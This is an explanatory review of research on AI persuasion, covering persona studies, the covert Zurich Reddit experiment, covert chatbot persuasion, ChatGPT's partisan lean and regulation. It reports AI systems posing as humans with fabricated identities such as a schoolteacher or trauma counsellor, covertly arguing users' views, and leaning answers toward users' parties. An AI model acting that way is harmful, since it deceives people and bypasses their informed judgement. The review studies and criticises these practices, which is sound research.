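An AI that poses as a member of a group usually has to pose as a person too. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tested whether posing as a person makes an AI more persuasive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade Americans that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. It introduced itself to some participants as an AI assistant and to others as Nicole, a 34-year-old schoolteacher from El Paso, Texas. When it posed as Nicole, it was instructed never to say that it was an AI.

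Other participants watched either a three-minute video of a real teacher making the case or an unrelated video. The study had 5,198 participants in all, and 3,412 of them answered again five weeks later. It measured support for immigrants' access to college aid and benefits as the average of three questions with five-point scales.

| Comparison | Immediately | After five weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Both chatbots, against the unrelated video | 0.363 | 0.206 |
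| Real teacher's video, against the unrelated video | 0.349 | 0.196 |
| "Nicole", against the chatbot that said it was an AI | 0.00 | 0.018 |

Claiming to be human made no detectable difference. The standard error of the immediate comparison is 0.033, so the claim is unlikely to have added more than about 0.065 points, less than a fifth of the chatbots' total effect. Just over half of that total effect remained after five weeks. The effect of the real teacher's video lasted equally well, so the persistence did not depend on the speaker being artificial.

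Two details weaken the comparison. The greetings that Chen and colleagues list for both chatbots begin with the label "AI Assistant:", and if participants saw it, they had little reason to believe Nicole was human. Nicole also wrote less, with a median of 233 words per conversation compared with 286 for the other chatbot. If more information makes a chatbot more persuasive, this difference could have hidden a small benefit from seeming human.

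Nicole's identity was also not matched to individual participants. She had a relevant job and lived near the border, but most participants were presumably not teachers from Texas. The experiment shows that this chatbot did not need to pass as human to persuade people, but it did not test how persuasive Nicole would have been if she had belonged to each reader's party or church.

### The accounts on ChangeMyView

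In surveys, people know they are taking part in research. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies on ChangeMyView without telling its users. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* describes how the accounts used fake identities and personal stories. The forum's moderators listed examples, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

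The team's anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), explains the procedure. Each post randomly received one of three kinds of reply:

- Generic replies used only the text of the post.
- Personalised replies also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments.
- "Community aligned" replies came from a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained on comments that had won deltas.

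For each post, models wrote 16 candidate replies and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content. The team then counted how many won a delta.

| Comments | Share that won a delta | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, community aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

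These figures led to reports that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people, but the comparison was not randomised. The human figure covers ordinary direct replies to posts, including careless ones, whereas each AI reply was the best of 16. The AI accounts also skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, and usually replied within about half an hour. Early replies on the forum win more deltas, although according to the draft, the results held after the team controlled for timing.

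The team also dropped more than half of the 1,061 posts it had commented on because they had been deleted, leaving 478 for analysis. If people who had changed their minds were more likely to leave their posts up, the AI success rates are too high. The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 AI comments, or 7.7%. The rate depends heavily on which comments are included, and this count covers more than the draft's analysis does, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

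The experiment provides even less evidence about speaker match, because claimed identity was not one of its conditions. For example, the team did not post the same argument with and without the claim to be a trauma counsellor, so it could not measure the claim's effect. Comparing personalised with generic replies tests tailoring, and the difference of 1.2 percentage points is well within the margin of error.

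The community-aligned replies come closest to testing whether it helps to sound like a member of the group, and they did about half as well as the other two kinds. But they came from a single retrained model, while the others came from a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The other replies may have done better because their arguments were better, so this result doesn't show that a familiar style puts readers off.

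### The objections and the researchers' reply

The forum's moderators made the experiment public on 26 April 2025. They objected that the researchers had experimented on people without their consent, in a community that prohibits AI-generated comments. One moderator, Logan MacGregor, who had joined the forum for its civil discussions, told The Washington Post (2025) that he felt violated by the experiment. The collection of personal details also caused concern. Swissinfo reported that Zurich's data protection commissioner was worried about the apparent profiling of users.

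The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but defended the decision. In an email quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, they argued that the subject's importance to society made such a study crucial, even if it meant disobeying the rules. Their argument has some force, since people who know that an account is artificial cannot show how a convincing fake would affect them. But it does not explain why some of the fakes had to pose as victims of sexual violence, or why the researchers had to deceive members of the public who had never agreed to take part in any study.

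According to the draft, the university's ethics committee approved the study. But a university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee had called the experiment "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, though its decisions were not legally binding (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). According to Retraction Watch, the researchers did not follow the recommendations, and the principal investigator received a formal warning. The team decided not to publish, so the short draft is the main record of the results.

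Researchers can deceive people who have agreed to take part in a study. Chen and colleagues told some of their survey volunteers that a chatbot was a teacher. A mock forum could work similarly, with volunteers who learn afterwards which members were real.

### When models play both sides

Simulations deceive no one, because a model also plays the reader, and they can run thousands of conversations cheaply. In *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, Roy (2025) gave one model the persona of a persuader and another the persona of a sceptic, then had them discuss propaganda claims. The two personas were 0%, 50% or 90% similar, and varying their similarity in this way resembles a test of speaker match.

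Roy would have preferred human sceptics but lacked the time and resources, and presumed that models trained on human writing have roughly human beliefs. Other evidence gives reason to doubt this, because models often fail to reproduce how real people's opinions change. If a model playing a churchgoer is more easily persuaded by another churchgoer, it may be reproducing the common belief that people listen to members of their own group.

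Roy measured persuasion by comparing the sceptic's answers before and after the discussion using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. This measure doesn't show the direction of a change. A sceptic whose probability of agreeing rises from 30% to 60% gets the same score as one whose probability falls from 60% to 30%, although only the first has moved towards the claim. Results from simulations like this are evidence about how models respond to personas. They can suggest experiments to run on people, but they can't replace those experiments.

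### Many accounts with one author

A single fake group member is less of a concern than the hundreds that one operator could run. Kim and colleagues cite a January 2026 *Science* article about the threat that "malicious AI swarms" could pose to democracy, and the Zurich draft warns of AI botnets that blend into online communities.

The number of AI-written comments could matter because people use what others say to judge what their group thinks. Suppose a town is debating a new tram line, and 12 accounts on a local forum, all presented as shopkeepers', post comments opposing it. A real shopkeeper might ignore one such comment, but 12 could convince her that most of her colleagues oppose the line. If one model wrote all 12, they aren't evidence of what shopkeepers think.

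This can change her opinion only if she believes the accounts belong to real shopkeepers, concludes that shopkeepers oppose the line, and then moves towards what she thinks is their view. Some evidence supports each step, but it comes from different settings.

The Zurich experiment shows that readers can mistake AI accounts for people. Its accounts collected more than 10,000 points of karma, Reddit's measure of reputation, and the draft reports that users never raised the possibility that AI had written the comments. But Reddit told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts before the experiment became public (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). A larger operation would reach more people but would also give a platform more to detect.

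Kim and colleagues' experiment shows that AI can change how people see their own group. A single polite, openly artificial chatbot made participants see their party as further from their own position, and this was the effect that lasted a month. Several chatbots that appeared to be human party members might have a stronger effect. However, participants did not change their own positions to match the view they attributed to the party.

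The evidence that people follow their group comes mainly from the party-endorsement experiments, where the cue was the position of a national leader or of nearly all of a party's members of Congress. A crowd of strangers online carries less authority, and readers may have other ways to find out what their group thinks. The shopkeeper in the example could ask the owner of the shop next door.

None of these studies tests whether many accounts with a shared identity persuade better than one, or better than the same number of accounts with no stated identity. Chen and colleagues mention flooding social media as a possibly cheaper way to persuade than chatbot conversations, but did not test it. A test would need to vary the number of accounts and the group they claim to belong to, while keeping the comments the same. Otherwise, researchers might credit the shared identity for an effect that came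 from readers seeing 12 arguments instead of one.

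## How far the effects reach in ordinary use

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers recruited people to read an argument or talk to a chatbot. Outside a study, a message has to reach people first, and many of those it reaches ignore it. Chen and colleagues, who tested the chatbot "Nicole", point out that research on AI has mostly measured whether voters accept a message rather than whether they receive it.

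### From one conversation to public opinion

A rough formula connects the effect measured in an experiment to a change in public opinion:

average change in the population = exposure × attention × attitude shift × persistence

Exposure is the share of the population that a message reaches, and attention is the share of those people who engage with it. The attitude shift here covers only people who engage. Persistence is the share of that shift that remains at the time that matters, such as election day. Opposing messages can then cancel some of what is left.

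A chatbot's average effect on the people it contacts is the share who engage, multiplied by how far their attitudes shift and how much of that shift lasts, so the effect is small if any one of these is small. If only one person in a hundred engages, a 10-point shift becomes an average of a tenth of a point across everyone contacted, even before any of it fades.

### The largest effects in experiments

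The strongest evidence for the attitude shift itself comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was an AI or a human. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

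The table shows attitude shifts on a 100-point scale, compared with people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Their attitude shift | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but this did not reliably make them more persuasive.

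The AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its checkable claims also fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

These effects did not require an identity match, such as belonging to the reader's party. The models were prompted to provide information. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. But all the persuaders were strangers, so the AI may not be more persuasive than a friend or family doctor whom the reader already trusts.

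The AI's advantage also held for a small real decision. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI raised donations by 21 pence on average and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

The other prominent result comes from *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, in which an AI argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election in the United States, Canada or Poland. According to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the think tank AEI, about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. That was roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. A pro-Trump chatbot moved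 Harris supporters by a little over two points, and the shifts in Canada and Poland averaged about ten points, according to an article on Brewminate.

Participants in these election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and they still had to pay attention to it.

### How much remains later

Both studies found that much of the effect faded. Roughly a third of the shift in the election experiments remained after more than a month, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among respondents, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect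 on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

A later message can make these effects fade faster. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, but later corrections reversed the increase. In ordinary life, a person who hears the false claim may never see the correction.

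### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

The closest test of ordinary use found a far smaller effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second and third groups used an unmodified chatbot, and people in the third then had one openly persuasive conversation.

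| Treatment | Attitude shift, standard deviations | Equivalent change on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, the covert chatbot shifted them by less than one point and the overt conversation shifted them by nine.

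This design lets exposure happen as it would in daily life, unlike a survey experiment. A person who asks a chatbot for recipes and help with emails gives it few chances to discuss economic policy. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

The average effect of 0.034 depends on both how often the subject came up and how persuasive the chatbot was when it did. Covert arguments could therefore be strong when people read them but have a small average effect because few people encountered them. Covertness is also not the only difference from the overt conversation, which concentrated on the policy and came after the period of ordinary use, so people had less time to forget it.

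The chatbot argued about one policy, and only when users brought it up. A system that raised the subject itself, or argued about many subjects at once, might have more influence, but the experiment didn't test this. The chatbot's claimed identity also didn't vary across the three groups, so the experiment cannot show whether a chatbot that presented itself as a fellow conservative or a fellow Catholic would have been more persuasive over eight weeks.

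### What ChatGPT told people before the midterms

A chatbot can favour one side without anybody telling it to persuade. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), researchers at Princeton University audited the accounts of 160 ChatGPT users between 31 October and 3 November 2026, just before the midterm elections. The users lived in five states with competitive Senate races (Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine).

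A browser extension put the same political questions to ChatGPT through each person's own account. It asked each question twice with memory on, which let the model draw on earlier conversations, and twice with memory off. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the current administration, voting advice and local election news. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told which answers had used memory.

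Asking twice under each setting was necessary because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice. The researchers could therefore calculate

effect of memory = average gap between answers with and without memory − average gap between answers with the same setting

The effect was 0.12 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. With memory on, answers also leaned 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party.

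The lean came mainly from what the answers emphasised. The judges found a voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for advice, and the sources and tone did not differ substantially. The lean in individual cases could be much larger than the average. For one Michigan Democrat whose main concern was protecting democracy, the answer without memory was neutral, while the answer with memory scored −3, the most pro-Democratic rating possible, and recommended voting for the party's candidate.

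The researchers never told ChatGPT the participants' party, but it could have inferred this from earlier chats. This is plausible because GPT-4o could often infer debate.org users' party from what they wrote. Such personalised answers resemble tailored arguments, but nobody had asked ChatGPT to persuade anyone. Some of the lean may simply come from addressing what the user cares about.

These results are preliminary and describe only ChatGPT's answers. Participants read the answers before sharing them, but the audit did not test whether a lean of this size changes anyone's mind or vote.

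### Strengthening a view and changing it

Campaigners usually want to move people towards their side, whatever their existing views, whereas an assistant that leans towards each user's party pushes Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions. The table shows invented averages for support of a policy, on a 100-point scale, in a population with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Everyone | Gap between parties |
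|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 70 | 50 | 40 |
| After a campaign that moves everyone 2 points | 32 | 72 | 52 | 40 |
| After answers that move each party 2 points towards its own side | 28 | 72 | 50 | 44 |

The campaign could change which side wins, but it leaves the parties as far apart as before. The personalised answers widen the gap between the parties without changing overall support, so a study that measured only average opinion would find no effect.

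The harm also differs from that of campaign persuasion. A voter persuaded by a campaign has at least met an argument she hadn't already accepted. If an assistant emphasises what supports a user's side, someone with a mistaken view may have fewer chances to discover the mistake. Two neighbours who ask the same question about tariffs may come away with different impressions of the facts, and neither can see the answer the other got.

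A company that tries only to please its users could also strengthen their views by accident. In the party-chatbot experiment by Kim and colleagues, people were more satisfied when the chatbot agreed with them. But the average lean in the Princeton audit was small, and people have long chosen newspapers and friends that agree with them. It matters how much an assistant adds to the reinforcement people already get this way, but nobody has measured it.

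### Two readings of the record

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI's success in experiments has not carried over to real politics. Some campaigns in the 2026 midterms used chatbots to text voters, and one reported that only 1.7% of targeted voters replied. Of those, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more. People may be reluctant in general to talk about politics with an AI. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in *Science*, gives a figure of 73 people out of 8,000, or about 0.9%.

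By the earlier formula, a 1.7% reply rate makes a large effect small when averaged over everyone texted. If a campaign texts 100,000 voters, 1,700 reply. Suppose, generously, that each of them shifts by 12.9 points, as people did after talking to the AI in the UK study. The average shift among everyone texted is 0.22 points. If only 1.9 points of that shift remain months later, the average falls to 0.03 points.

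Some of Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. He notes that Republican groups did about 90% of the spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and the Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements. He also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations, in which none of the five operations gained much of an audience. That is little evidence about operations that OpenAI failed to detect.

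The opposing reading is that the experiments show a capability somebody could use once they find a way to reach people. Campaigns are already trying, and CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that their chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day. In simulations, Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter with a chatbot would cost $48 to $74, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. They also found traditional methods much easier to expand, and concluded in 2025 that chatbots probably did not yet pose a substantial threat to democratic societies.

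A company that runs a popular assistant has less trouble reaching voters. In surveys cited by the Algorithms+Elections Project, between 8% and 40% of American adults said they had used AI for election information, depending on the question. These people come to the chatbot with a question, so it doesn't have to compete for their attention. Even an effect of one percentage point, as in Kalla's experiment, could matter in a close referendum if a widely used assistant had that effect on most voters. Audits like Princeton's could expose a company that tried to sway voters this way, though a deliberate lean could be hard to distinguish from an accidental one.

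The two readings are compatible because one concerns effects so far and the other concerns possible effects. The evidence so far favours small effects for campaigns that have to approach strangers. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. There is less evidence about assistants that people consult every day, and Kalla tested only one policy, which is not enough to rule out a larger effect on other subjects.

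### What developers and the EU restrict

Developers have disagreed about whether persuasion belongs among the most serious risks. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, tracked persuasion alongside risks such as cyberattacks. The company rated its o1 model a medium risk for persuasion. Chen and colleagues criticise that rating because it relied mainly on people's opinions of how persuasive the messages were. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025 and said it would address persuasion through its usage policies, including limits on political campaigning, and by monitoring for misuse.

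Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The threshold concerns models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. A small lean in a model's answers about elections would fall far below that threshold.

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the resulting decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

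This follows a distinction that Simon also draws between persuasion, which offers reasons that people can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which bypasses their judgement or deceives them. A chatbot that openly gives a voter 30 accurate facts would probably be legal under the ban. One that pretends to be a local teacher is deceptive, but a regulator would still have to show that it distorted a decision and that significant harm was likely. Separate provisions classify systems intended to influence elections as high-risk and require chatbots to make clear that they are AI, unless it is obvious.

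The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, addresses identity-matched arguments more directly. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that signatories must assess, and its description of that risk includes personalised targeting and multi-turn conversations. This gives developers a reason to test tailored arguments, but it doesn't settle how to test them.

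### What an evaluation should vary

A chatbot that shares the reader's party, has her profile, cites many facts and hides its purpose might persuade her for any of those reasons. Researchers can separate these effects only by assigning each feature independently.

| What varies | Versions | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker identity | Reader's party, other party, no stated party | The words of the argument |
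| Tailoring | Correct profile, wrong profile, no profile | The stated speaker and the side argued |
| Information | Many checkable claims, few checkable claims | The speaker, tone and length |
| Disclosure | None, "this is an AI", "this AI will try to persuade you" | The argument and the stated party |

Studies need to test the effect of information separately because it could easily be mistaken for an effect of identity. A model given a profile may write more or mention more facts. In experiments on conspiracy beliefs, *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that an AI told to persuade without evidence brought only 5.7% of believers below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 16.5% for the standard version. Asking for the shortest persuasive replies halved the length of the conversations and cut the number of claims by about a third, with no clear loss of persuasion. Researchers who match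 word counts should therefore also count the claims.

Disclosure is complicated because an AI label can make people less guarded. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model wrote every reply, but participants believed they were talking either to an AI or to another person. When they thought it was an AI, they argued less and were persuaded more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to change its mind. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that people reading written messages were also more receptive to opposing arguments when they thought an AI had written them.

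An evaluation should therefore separate disclosing that the speaker is an AI from disclosing its goal. Even disclosing the goal has mixed results. Participants in *Just the Facts* changed their beliefs about as much when they knew the AI would try to persuade them, whereas *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a warning before the conversation gave some protection.

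The evaluation also has to be large, because the effects of identity and tailoring seem to be small. For two equal groups, the number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference is roughly

participants = (5.6 × s / d)²

Here d is the difference in attitude shift, and s is the standard deviation of the final ratings after adjusting for people's initial ratings. If s is 15 points, detecting a 4-point difference takes about 440 people, and detecting the 0.43 points that tailoring added in the earlier UK experiments takes about 38,000. Researchers can save some effort by varying every factor in the same experiment, since each person then contributes to every comparison. But testing whether tailoring works better when the speaker shares the reader's party takes four times as many people for a difference of the same size.

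It is hard to justify testing whether a model can persuade real people on dangerous subjects, such as recruitment to terrorism. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* proposes also measuring whether a model tries to persuade, because simulated readers are unreliable and an attempt that fails on one person might work on someone more vulnerable.

Studies of ordinary political subjects should measure changes in opinion, including weeks later, rather than how persuasive the message seemed. Researchers should report the gap between groups as well as the average, or they will miss reinforcement of existing views. They should also let some participants use the chatbot for their own purposes, as Kalla's did, and record how often the subject comes up. They could then tell whether a small effect occurred because the arguments failed or because hardly anyone saw them.
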